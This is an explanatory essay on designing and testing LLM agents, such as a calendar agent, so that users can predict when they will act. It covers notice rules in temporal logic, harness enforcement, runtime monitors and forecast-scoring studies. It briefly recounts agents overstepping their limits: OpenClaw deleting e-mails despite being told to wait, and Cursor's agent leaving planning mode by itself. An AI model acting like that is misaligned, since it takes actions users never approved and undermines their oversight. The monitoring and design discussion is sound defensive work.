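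| Veto window | The user can cancel until the agent makes the move | Messages telling OpenClaw to stop had no effect |
| Quiet hours | No moves from 22:00 to 07:00 | Users can't answer an agent while they are asleep |
| Who may change the mode | Only the user can turn planning mode off | Cursor's agent went from planning to editing by itself |
| Report of a delayed or dropped action | A message if the agent hasn't moved the entry after 5 minutes | Airliners flew past the point where they should have begun to descend |

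The requirement also has to define which step counts as the action. For example, moving a meeting means changing the calendar and e-mailing the guests. If the agent sends the e-mails first, a notice period that ends with the calendar change ends too late. The safest choice is to treat the first effect that anyone else can see as the action.

The parts can conflict. If a guest declines at 03:00, the quiet hours forbid a move, but the five-minute limit requires either a move or a message that might wake the user. One solution is to start the five minutes at 07:00. The agent can still work out a new time overnight, because quiet hours only need to cover actions that take effect.

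### Three rules in symbols

*Metric temporal logic* is a notation for rules about the order of events and the time between them. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying how LLM agents must behave. Ordinary temporal logic can express order but not elapsed time. For example, a company that pays an invoice months later still complies with the rule in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice.

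The metric version adds time limits. Three operators are enough here, with times in minutes:

- **G** means "at every moment".
- **F**<sub>[0,5]</sub> means "at some moment in the next 5 minutes".
- **P**<sub>[2,10]</sub> means "at some moment between 10 and 2 minutes ago".

The letter x stands for one particular action, so that an announcement about Thursday's meeting can't count as notice for Friday's lunch.

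The notice rule is that the agent announces every non-urgent action 2 to 10 minutes beforehand:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{act}(x) \land \lnot\,\text{urgent}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{P}_{[2,10]}\ \text{announce}(x)\big)$$

The planning rule is that the agent makes no changes in planning mode:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{planning} \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{act}(x)\big)$$

The deadline rule is that within 5 minutes of a trigger, the agent acts or reports a delay:

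$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{trigger}(x) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,(\text{act}(x) \lor \text{delay}(x))\big)$$

A designer should check that an agent can obey all the rules at once. An agent that can't announce a move before the trigger has to announce it within three minutes after, to give at least two minutes' notice and still act by the five-minute deadline. If the minimum notice were six minutes, such an agent could never meet the deadline and would have to report a delay every time.

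### Checking a log

Suppose the calendar agent produces this log one afternoon.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:59:40 | A guest declines Thursday's meeting |
| 14:00:00 | The agent announces that it will move Thursday's meeting |
| 14:01:10 | The agent moves Thursday's meeting |
| 14:10:00 | A new entry clashes with Friday's lunch |
| 14:11:00 | The agent announces that it will move Friday's lunch |
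| 14:14:30 | The agent moves Friday's lunch |
| 14:20:00 | The user turns on planning mode |
| 14:30:00 | A guest declines Monday's meeting |
| 14:40:00 | The log ends |

The agent moved Thursday's meeting 70 seconds after announcing the change. This breaks the notice rule, even if the user wanted exactly that move. To obey the notice and deadline rules, the agent had to act between 14:02:00 and 14:04:40.

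The agent followed every rule for Friday's lunch. It gave three and a half minutes' notice and moved the lunch four and a half minutes after the trigger. For Monday's meeting, it followed the planning rule by leaving the calendar alone. But it also didn't report a delay, so it broke the deadline rule once 14:35:00 passed.

At 14:33 a checking program couldn't yet have given a result for Monday's meeting, because the agent still had two minutes left. Alamdari and colleagues' monitor therefore has three verdicts: satisfied, violated and not yet decided. A rule without a time limit can stay undecided for much longer. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a trigger that requires a later response leaves the duty pending until the response comes or the session ends. The paper's "next" operator refers to the agent's next action, whether that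 comes a second or a day later.

An agent could also satisfy the three rules without being predictable. It could turn planning mode off by itself and then edit, so the requirement has to limit who may change the mode. It could report a delay and then never act. The requirement can easily prevent this by treating each delay report as a new trigger, unless the agent reports that it has dropped the action. The agent could also announce every possible action every five minutes, so that anything it did had the required notice. This is harder to rule out, but a log would show how many of the announced actions never happened.

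A single call that moves a calendar entry may delete the old entry, create a new one and notify the guests. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, warn that a monitor must assign all the facts from such a call to the same point in time. If it advances one step per fact, its time windows stretch without any sign of an error.

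Fixed time limits may also be too crude. A meeting with twenty guests probably needs more notice than a lunch for two, but this kind of logic requires constant limits. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a workaround in which the software calculates the deadline when the request arrives and records it with the event, so the check only has to compare two times.

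### Rushby's search for a surprise

A log can show that an agent broke a rule, but only after the agent has run. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) presents a way to look for surprises in a design before anyone uses it. Rushby describes both the system and the user's mental model of it as *state machines*. A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program called a *model checker* then runs the two machines together and tries every order of events to look for one that makes them disagree.

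Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the selected altitude. At 4,000 feet the captain switched from vertical speed mode to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot entered a separate levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture.

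A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. If the captain had turned the wheel just before the autopilot changed mode, altitude capture would have stayed armed and the aircraft should have levelled off as planned.

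Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether altitude capture is armed. The pilot's mental model has only one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button turns this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude turns it off. The mental model leaves out the autopilot's levelling-off mode, which is reasonable as long as the omission never leads to a wrong prediction.

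The two machines agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at exactly those times when capture is armed or the autopilot is levelling off. The model checker, Murφ, found this sequence in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a stop | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
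| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

In the third row, the autopilot has disarmed capture but will still level off, so the pilot's expectation remains correct. That expectation becomes wrong only if the pilot then does something that would have been harmless a moment earlier.

Rushby tried a repair that other researchers had suggested, which was to keep capture armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude. Murφ then found a new mismatch: a pilot who pressed altitude hold during the climb also disarmed capture without expecting to. Rushby undid that part of the change. Murφ next found that pressing the capture button again, to cancel, didn't stop a levelling-off that had already begun. After Rushby made the system ignore the button once levelling-off had begun, Murφ searched all seven states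 that the model could reach and found no mismatch.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation at random, which produced many mismatches. Rushby then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the simulated pilot check it before every action. This made the pilot's expectation correct after each of the pilot's own actions, so the method can also test whether a display gives people the information they need.

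The model is much simpler than an aircraft, and Rushby doesn't claim that it matches the real autopilot. It also contains no clock, so the aircraft can approach its target altitude a second or an hour after the pilot arms capture. The search can therefore find sequences of events that could surprise someone, but the notice period needed to prevent the surprise has to be determined another way.

### The same search for a language-model agent

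A designer can check a design without listing everything a language model might do, which would be impossible. Rushby deliberately left physical limits out of his model of the aircraft, so in the model it could reach its target altitude before coming near it. If the pilot's expectation always holds in this looser model, it also holds in a stricter one. In the same way, a designer can assume that the language model might propose any action at any moment, and check whether the harness still keeps the agent within the user's expectations.

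OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's e-mails can illustrate this check. Suppose the description of the agent has one variable, whether the instruction to wait is still in the conversation, and the agent may delete e-mails only if it isn't. The user's model also has one variable, whether the user has given permission. A model checker would quickly find the sequence in which the user tells the agent to wait, the software drops that instruction when it shortens the conversation, and the agent deletes an e-mail. If the harness stored the instruction outside the conversation and blocked deletions until the user gave permission, that sequence would no longer be possible.

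This generously assumes that the model always obeys an instruction it can see. Without that assumption, the search would find a shorter sequence, in which the agent ignores the instruction.

### A cruise control that resumed by itself

To predict when a system will act, a user must be able to tell which state it is in, as well as know its rules. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses an incident in which Degani, driving on a rainy night, set the cruise control to 40 mph in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to drive at 60, which overrode the cruise control without turning it off. About ten miles later he took an exit that sloped down and then up to a busy junction, and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. Just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into the junction, which was luckily empty.

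The analysis divides the system into five levels.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed |
| 2 | On, not engaged | Controls the speed |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored | Controls the speed |
| 4 | Engaged, but overridden | Holds the accelerator down |
| 5 | Actively controlling the speed | Does nothing |

Only the change from level 4 to level 5 can happen automatically, when the car slows to the stored speed. At level 2 the car would keep slowing down. But the switches look the same at levels 2 and 4, and this car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. A driver who doesn't remember pressing the button therefore can't predict what will happen after lifting their foot, even if they know exactly how the system works.

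Andre and Degani assume that a driver shouldn't have to remember earlier steps, and want the display to show the current state instead. The same standard would suit agents with standing instructions. A user who told the calendar agent in March to move meetings whenever the traffic forecast worsens may have forgotten the instruction by June. A visible list of active triggers would help that user more than another explanation of how triggers work.

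### Why the harness should enforce the rules

The easiest way to impose a timing rule on a language-model agent is to put it in the instructions, but models may not follow it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) told three agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks, and measured the time with a clock the agents couldn't change. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When given 16 times as long for the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long.

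This is indirect evidence about notice periods, because working for an hour is harder than waiting two minutes, which an agent can do with a sleep command. But one of the failures would matter for any timing rule. When asked to work for 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

Fable and Astra kept most of their differences when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped their harnesses. This doesn't show that harnesses hardly matter, because neither one enforced the time. Each only passed the request to the model, which had to follow it. Sol and Astra also differed, even though they ran in the same harness, so a user who has learned one model's timing might have to start again after an upgrade, while a rule in the harness would stay the same.

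Better evidence for enforcement comes from tests of rules about the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested customer-service agents with rules such as confirming who a customer is before opening an order. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With a program that checked each call before it ran, both reached 100%. Newer models would probably do better without enforcement, but the program's guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is.

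A harness could enforce the notice rule by holding back each action. When the model submits a move, the harness announces it, waits two minutes, and carries it out unless the user cancels. To enforce the planning rule, the harness can refuse every call that would change the calendar while planning mode is on. The deadline rule requires an action, so blocking can't enforce it, but the harness can send the delay report itself when the five minutes run out, even if the model is stuck.

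These checks add hardly any computing time. Kekatos and colleagues report that theirs, which also covered rules about location and content, took microseconds per event. In their simulations, an agent that didn't know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the checks and in none with them. After a refusal, the agent found a permitted way to finish about four times out of five.

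A second language model could read the log instead, but it may be worse at this than a simple program. Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event followed another in a made-up log. Small models began to make mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing at longer distances. The best models handled this rule well, but they also got worse with distance when the rule was more complex. Language models did better when they labelled what had happened at each step and a conventional program applied the rule to the labels. For the calendar agent, the harness already records the time and type of every call, which provides most of the labels.

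### What the harness cannot guarantee

The harness can't make an action correct, and it can control only the actions that pass through it. If the agent can also change the calendar by running a script, the notice rule doesn't cover those changes. Kekatos and colleagues found that their guarantees failed when the list of monitored tools was incomplete or someone could forge the evidence. Alamdari and colleagues' proof also assumes that every label is right.

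The announcement can be misleading too. If the model writes it, "tidying up Thursday" may mean cancelling a meeting. The harness can avoid this by generating the announcement from the exact call it is holding and restarting the timer if the model changes that call. It still can't ensure that the user reads the message.

These checks during operation are still needed after a design check of Rushby's kind. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for information integrity, reports that verifying a whole system that contains a language model before it runs is currently impractical. Designers can search the harness's modes for surprises beforehand, but they need a monitor to catch model behavior that the description left out.

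### The cost of waiting

Even short notice periods add up when an agent acts often. A coding agent that made 200 edits and waited two minutes before each would spend six hours and 40 minutes waiting. Few users would accept that delay, and most would probably stop reading the announcements long before the end.

The delay is much shorter if the agent announces related actions together. One notice for all 200 edits adds two minutes, and the agent can use that time to prepare the edits in a separate copy of the project. A user at the desk can also press a button to start immediately, and the start is still predictable because the user's click causes it.

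Waiting can also make a correct action wrong, because someone may book the agent's intended slot between the announcement and the move. The harness should check the calendar again before it releases the move, and withdraw the announcement if the slot is taken. Because of this risk, notice makes sense where people would use it to prepare or object, but not for an edit that nobody else can see and the agent can easily undo.

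### Actions that can't wait

The notice rule needs an exception for emergencies, like the one in the driving rules, and the word "urgent" provides it. But if the language model decides what is urgent, it can avoid giving notice by classifying any action as urgent. The harness should instead apply a fixed test, such as whether the trigger is on a short list and the harm would occur before the notice period ends. For the calendar agent, the list might contain only cancellations of calls that start within two minutes. The agent should also report an urgent action as soon as it acts, so that the user doesn't discover it later.

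Users may not remember the exceptions when they need them. Barshi and colleagues note that people's mental models fade without practice and get worse under stress and fatigue. On Lion Air flight 610, the first of the two 737 MAX crashes, a stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout the flight. The first officer had trouble finding a checklist, which Barshi and colleagues consider a likely sign of stress. A list of exceptions a user read once during setup would be even harder to recall, which is a reason to keep the list short and have the agent do the same simple thing each time.

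### When the assumed mental model is wrong

The most serious weakness of Rushby's method is that someone has to guess what users believe. Rushby accepts that a person's mental model can't be read directly, but argues that a plausible one is enough because the aim is to find bad designs, not to prove that a design is safe. If the search finds a mismatch, the design will mislead anyone who holds the assumed model, which may be reason enough to change it. A design that passes the search could still mislead users who hold a different model.

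Designers can reduce this risk by trying several models. Rushby suggests turning the instruction manual into a state machine to see whether someone who believed every word of it would still be surprised. He also suggests leaving out the parts that people rarely use, since they tend to forget those. For agents, it would make sense to include a model of a user who treats an instruction in the chat as a setting, as the Replit and OpenClaw users both did.

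The result can depend on the choice of user model. A designer who assumed every user knew that long conversations could erase instructions would have found no mismatch in the OpenClaw example, but Yue would still have been surprised.

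## How to test whether people can predict when an agent will act

Designers can learn what users believe about an agent by asking them what they expect it to do. They have to ask before the agent acts, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw an action coming.

An agent's log can't replace these forecasts. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, records when an agent observes the screen, when it commits to an action and when the application receives that action. Such timestamps can show that a click came too late to be valid, but not whether anyone expected the click at that time.

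Other recent studies do ask people about timing, but only whether the moment was a good one. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 13 of 16 users gave an assistant at least 5 out of 7 for stepping in at appropriate moments. *ProAgent* (2025) put a similar question to 20 people. For *FLUID* (2026), three raters judged different starting times for the same spoken advice. Help that came as a complete surprise could get top marks in any of these studies, just as it could fall on an ideal turn in *When Should AI Chime In?*

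### Two agents with the same log

Suppose researchers build a test version of the calendar agent that moves a meeting exactly 12 minutes after a required guest declines but does nothing when an optional guest declines. One group of users knows this rule and sees every reply as it arrives, while the other group does neither.

The agent makes the same correct moves at the same moments for both groups, and both groups have the same work to do. If one group predicts the moves much better, the likely reason is what its members knew.

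The study could run like this:

1. Each user manages the calendar in four two-hour sessions while doing other office tasks.
2. The researchers choose eight stopping points per session in advance, without regard to what the agent will be doing. Users don't know when the stops will come.
3. At each stop, the software pauses the session and asks how likely the agent is to move a meeting in the next ten minutes.
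4. It also asks for an interval, such as 10 to 20 minutes from now, that has an 80% chance of containing the next move.
5. The session continues, and the log shows what the agent did.

Many of the ten-minute periods should contain no move, and some of these should come just after an optional guest declines. Otherwise users could score well by always predicting a move, and the study wouldn't show whether they know when the agent will leave the calendar alone.

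Because the delay is longer than ten minutes, users who know the rule and have followed the replies can answer the first question perfectly. If they still do badly, the rule is probably too hard to apply while doing other work.

Choosing the stops in advance keeps the questions from hinting at an action, which was a problem with Sarter and Woods's simulator questions. The best-known method of this kind, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, freezes a task at unpredictable moments and asks people what is happening and what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Some of the others had stopped the task only once or twice.

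Freezing a task also has critics. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, had 86 people watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and people wrote down the state of the dials. The accuracy of their answers was only weakly related to how many crossings they caught, perhaps because answering depended on memory.

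The calendar study could leave the screen visible during a stop, since it tests what users can predict with the information they normally have. The stops would still interrupt people, and repeated questions might make them pay more attention to the agent than usual. A comparison group that gets no questions would show whether the questions change how people work.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

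The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If the agent acts, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. If the agent doesn't act, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81.

Squaring the difference gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a user believes a move is 70% likely, and lower scores are better. Answering 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 1.0 gives 0.30. If the score were the plain difference, the honest answer would score 0.42 on average and the exaggerated one 0.30, so the user would do better by pretending to be certain. Statisticians call a score *proper* if an honest forecast always gets the best expected result. According to *Proper scoring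 rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such scores originated in weather forecasting.

The next table shows one user's forecasts at five stops. The last column gives the scores of someone who always answers 0.4, knowing only that the agent acted in 40% of the ten-minute periods in earlier sessions.

| Stop | User's forecast | Did the agent act? | User's score | Score for always answering 0.4 |
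|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | 0.24 |

The user's forecasts score about twice as well as forecasts based on the past frequency. Most of the user's penalty comes from the third stop, where an optional guest might have declined and the user expected a move that didn't happen.

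### Scoring a forecast of the time

The *interval score* adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing the action. For an interval from L to U that should contain the action with probability 1 − α, it is

$$\text{interval score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the interval to the action}).$$

The distance is zero if the action falls inside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each minute outside the interval adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are again better.

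| Interval forecast | Agent acts after 15 minutes | Agent acts after 26 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 minutes | 2 | 2 + 10 × 10 = 102 |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 10 | 10 + 10 × 6 = 70 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 25 | 25 |

*FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasts, describes the score as a penalty on both "cowardice" and "recklessness". A user can't score well by always answering "some time today" or by guessing a single minute. The best strategy is to choose an interval so that there is a 10% chance the agent acts before it and a 10% chance the agent acts after it. Researchers should explain the strategy to users in these words, because few people know what an 80% interval is.

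Sometimes researchers stop observing before the agent acts. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, face the same problem with flood forecasts that look only seven days ahead. They show that researchers can still score interval forecasts fairly, but not forecasts of the average time.

In the calendar study, the researchers could follow the agent for 30 minutes after each stop and record any later action as happening at 30 minutes. If the agent doesn't act in that time, a forecast of 10 to 20 minutes scores 10 + 10 × 10 = 110. A user who expected no action in that time sets both ends of the interval to 30 and scores 0.

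Some users may also leave early. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, 2026) extends proper scores to observations that end at different times, assuming that when an observation ends is unrelated to when the event would have happened. This assumption would be reasonable for a user who leaves to catch a train, but not for one who leaves because the agent has been inactive for so long.

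### What to compare the scores with

A low Brier score means little without a comparison. If the agent acts in only 5% of the ten-minute periods, someone who always answers 0.05 averages about 0.048 without understanding anything about the agent. The study should therefore report how much better users score than someone who always answers with the agent's past frequency of acting.

To learn why users predict well or badly, researchers can separately vary whether users are told the agent's rule and whether they can see the guests' replies that trigger it. One group gets both, one gets only the explanation, one sees only the replies, and one gets neither. An explanation alone probably won't help much, since the user can't see when a guest declines. People who see only the replies might work out the rule over the four sessions.

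More information should improve a forecast, but only if the forecaster uses it correctly. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasts of when a product will fail, where the time to failure has three parts that average three months, two months and one month. A forecaster who knows the actual length of the first part scores 0.949 on a proper score where lower is better, and one who knows the first two parts scores 0.495. A third forecaster also knows the first two parts but wrongly believes the last part averages three months, and scores 1.001, slightly worse than the forecaster who knows only the first part. A user who sees a guest decline but wrongly believes the agent waits an hour before acting may likewise forecast worse than someone who sees nothing.

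In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays for an automated car on 48 drivers in a simulator. The car sometimes failed to deal with a hazard and gave no warning. Depending on the group, drivers saw what the car had detected, the path it planned to take, both or neither. Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while showing the planned path increased their trust the most. But the drivers rated their own awareness, so the study doesn't measure how well they could predict what the car would do.

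New and experienced users need separate scores. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), users misunderstood when and why they had to take over from an agent. A developer who tests only with colleagues might never discover this problem. It would be best to follow the same people from their first session to their last, which the surveys of airline pilots didn't do.

After a model update, what users have learned about when the agent acts may no longer hold, unless the harness enforces the timing. To test this, researchers could replace the model halfway through the study for a random half of the users and compare the two groups' next forecasts. Users who have learned the old model's patterns, such as how long it usually works before making a change, may forecast less accurately but feel just as confident.

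In all these comparisons, researchers should first average each person's scores, because one user's 32 forecasts are not independent. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group, a study needs about 40 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between groups.

### Missed chances and time spent watching

A forecast is useful only if it helps people do something, and the researchers could test this in an extra session. They could give users information that the agent lacks, for instance by having a colleague phone to say that Thursday's meeting must not move. The user can block the move until it happens, and the study counts how many unwanted moves each user failed to block.

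A user could also block every unwanted move by staring at the calendar for two hours, so the study should record how long people watch it, for example with eye tracking. In de Winter and colleagues' experiment, people who looked at more of the dials as the pointers crossed the limit also caught more crossings (r = 0.78).

Users who watch an agent less are not always better at predicting when it will act. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners monitored an agent depended on time and fatigue as well as risk and trust. A group that watches less and misses more unwanted moves may just be tired. If the users who know the rule watch less and still block as many unwanted moves, being able to predict when the agent will act has probably saved them effort.

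### Forecasts of what, but not when

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored users' forecasts of when an agent would act, though several have asked people to predict what a system would do. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), for example, 25 people predicted the next actions of simple scripted agents. Earlier user studies, which *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) summarises, suggest that people coordinate more easily with a robot if they can predict the rest of its plan. These earlier studies looked at which steps the robot would take, not when it would take them.

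Liu and colleagues came close to studying how people predict when an agent will act. But their only evidence of when people had expected help came from interviews afterwards, so they couldn't score those expectations.

Research on predicting what a system will do gives a good reason to collect forecasts instead of asking people whether an agent feels predictable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they saw the model's explanation of an earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

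Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared how predictable 200 people found a program with how well they could predict it. Participants saw the program label 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its labels for new reviews. They also rated statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner." These ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of correct predictions.

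When Schuff and colleagues made the program more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't report finding it less predictable. Each level of randomness had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in the ratings. People gave higher ratings when the program displayed its explanations as coloured text rather than bar charts, but there was no clear difference in accuracy. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, and so believed they understood the program. A calendar user could make the same mistake by assuming that the agent will act when a sensible colleague would.

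How predictable an agent feels to users is still worth measuring, because it may affect how they behave. Users who wrongly feel sure that the agent won't act for an hour have little reason to check on it, and are probably at more risk than users who know they can't predict when it will act.

### A small study that measured both

A student project at Delft University of Technology shows how little a small study can establish. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) had 27 people collect coloured blocks with the help of one of four agents. The first agent told its partner what it knew about the blocks and rooms, the second said what it was doing, the third shared both, and the fourth shared both and added explanations. The researchers paused the game and asked what the agent would do next, such as which room it would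 enter, but never asked when it would act.

People predicted correctly between 82% and 89% of the time, with no significant difference between the agents. The study could have missed an effect of the information, because each agent had only six or seven partners and the game was so simple that people predicted accurately before the agent had told them anything. The paper also gives the p-value of this comparison as 1.31, which is impossible for a probability; the other figures imply about 0.87.

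Nagy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 between measured and felt predictability, much higher than the 0.05 that Schuff and colleagues found. The four agents' average scores alone produce the 0.47, so the calculation apparently used four points instead of 27 people. With four points, two unrelated measures will have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about half the time.

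The paper's most prominent finding, that experienced people found the agents more predictable, is also based on too little data. The reported correlation of 0.998 matches one calculated from only the averages for three levels of experience, and the most experienced group had three members. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small and recommend repeating the study with more people and a harder task.

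### How to game the test

If an agent never acts, users who notice this will forecast a 0% chance of action at every stop and get a perfect Brier score of 0. Comparing their score with that of a forecast based on past frequencies shows that they have demonstrated no skill, because that forecast also scores 0.

A prediction test can miss an agent that consistently acts too late. Suppose a guest declines a 14:00 meeting at 09:00, but the agent always waits until 18:00 to move the meeting. Users can predict this almost perfectly, and much better than a forecast based on past frequency, even though the move comes too late to be useful. Detecting the problem requires a separate measure of appropriate timing, such as the share of moves made while they can still help.

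The choice of questions can also make an agent seem more predictable than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 stops fall in the quiet hours, when everyone knows the agent won't act, and users answer 0.5 at the other ten. The average Brier score is 0.025, although users know nothing about when the agent acts during the day. Researchers should therefore report scores for the quiet hours separately.

A long forecasting period makes the test too easy. Anyone who knows that an agent acts every day can predict that it will act within the next 24 hours. The period should match the time users need to prepare, so ten minutes is reasonable if users need that long to finish an edit.

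Users can game the test too, especially if researchers pay them for good scores. A user who predicts that the agent won't act can make the prediction come true by blocking the action. Researchers should therefore prevent users from starting or stopping the agent during forecasting sessions, and test blocking separately.

### Three results side by side

The next table shows invented results for four calendar agents that each had 100 meetings to move. The last two columns give average Brier scores.

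| Agent | Correct moves | Moves at a suitable moment | Users' forecasts | Past frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible rule | 96 | 82 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Hidden rule | 96 | 82 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Waits until 18:00 | 96 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the table, the first two agents differ only in the users' forecasts. If the table left out the count of suitable moments, the agent that waits until 18:00 would look like the best of the three that do any work. If it showed only the forecasts, the agent that never acts would rank first.

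Combining the results into one number would hide these differences again. FinBench reports a combined score for quick overviews, but its main results are the separate scores, because the combined score depends on how its designers weight the parts. For the calendar agents, the right weights would depend on the user. An agent that makes its moves at 18:00 might suit someone who plans each day the evening before, but would be useless to someone whose meetings often change on the day.
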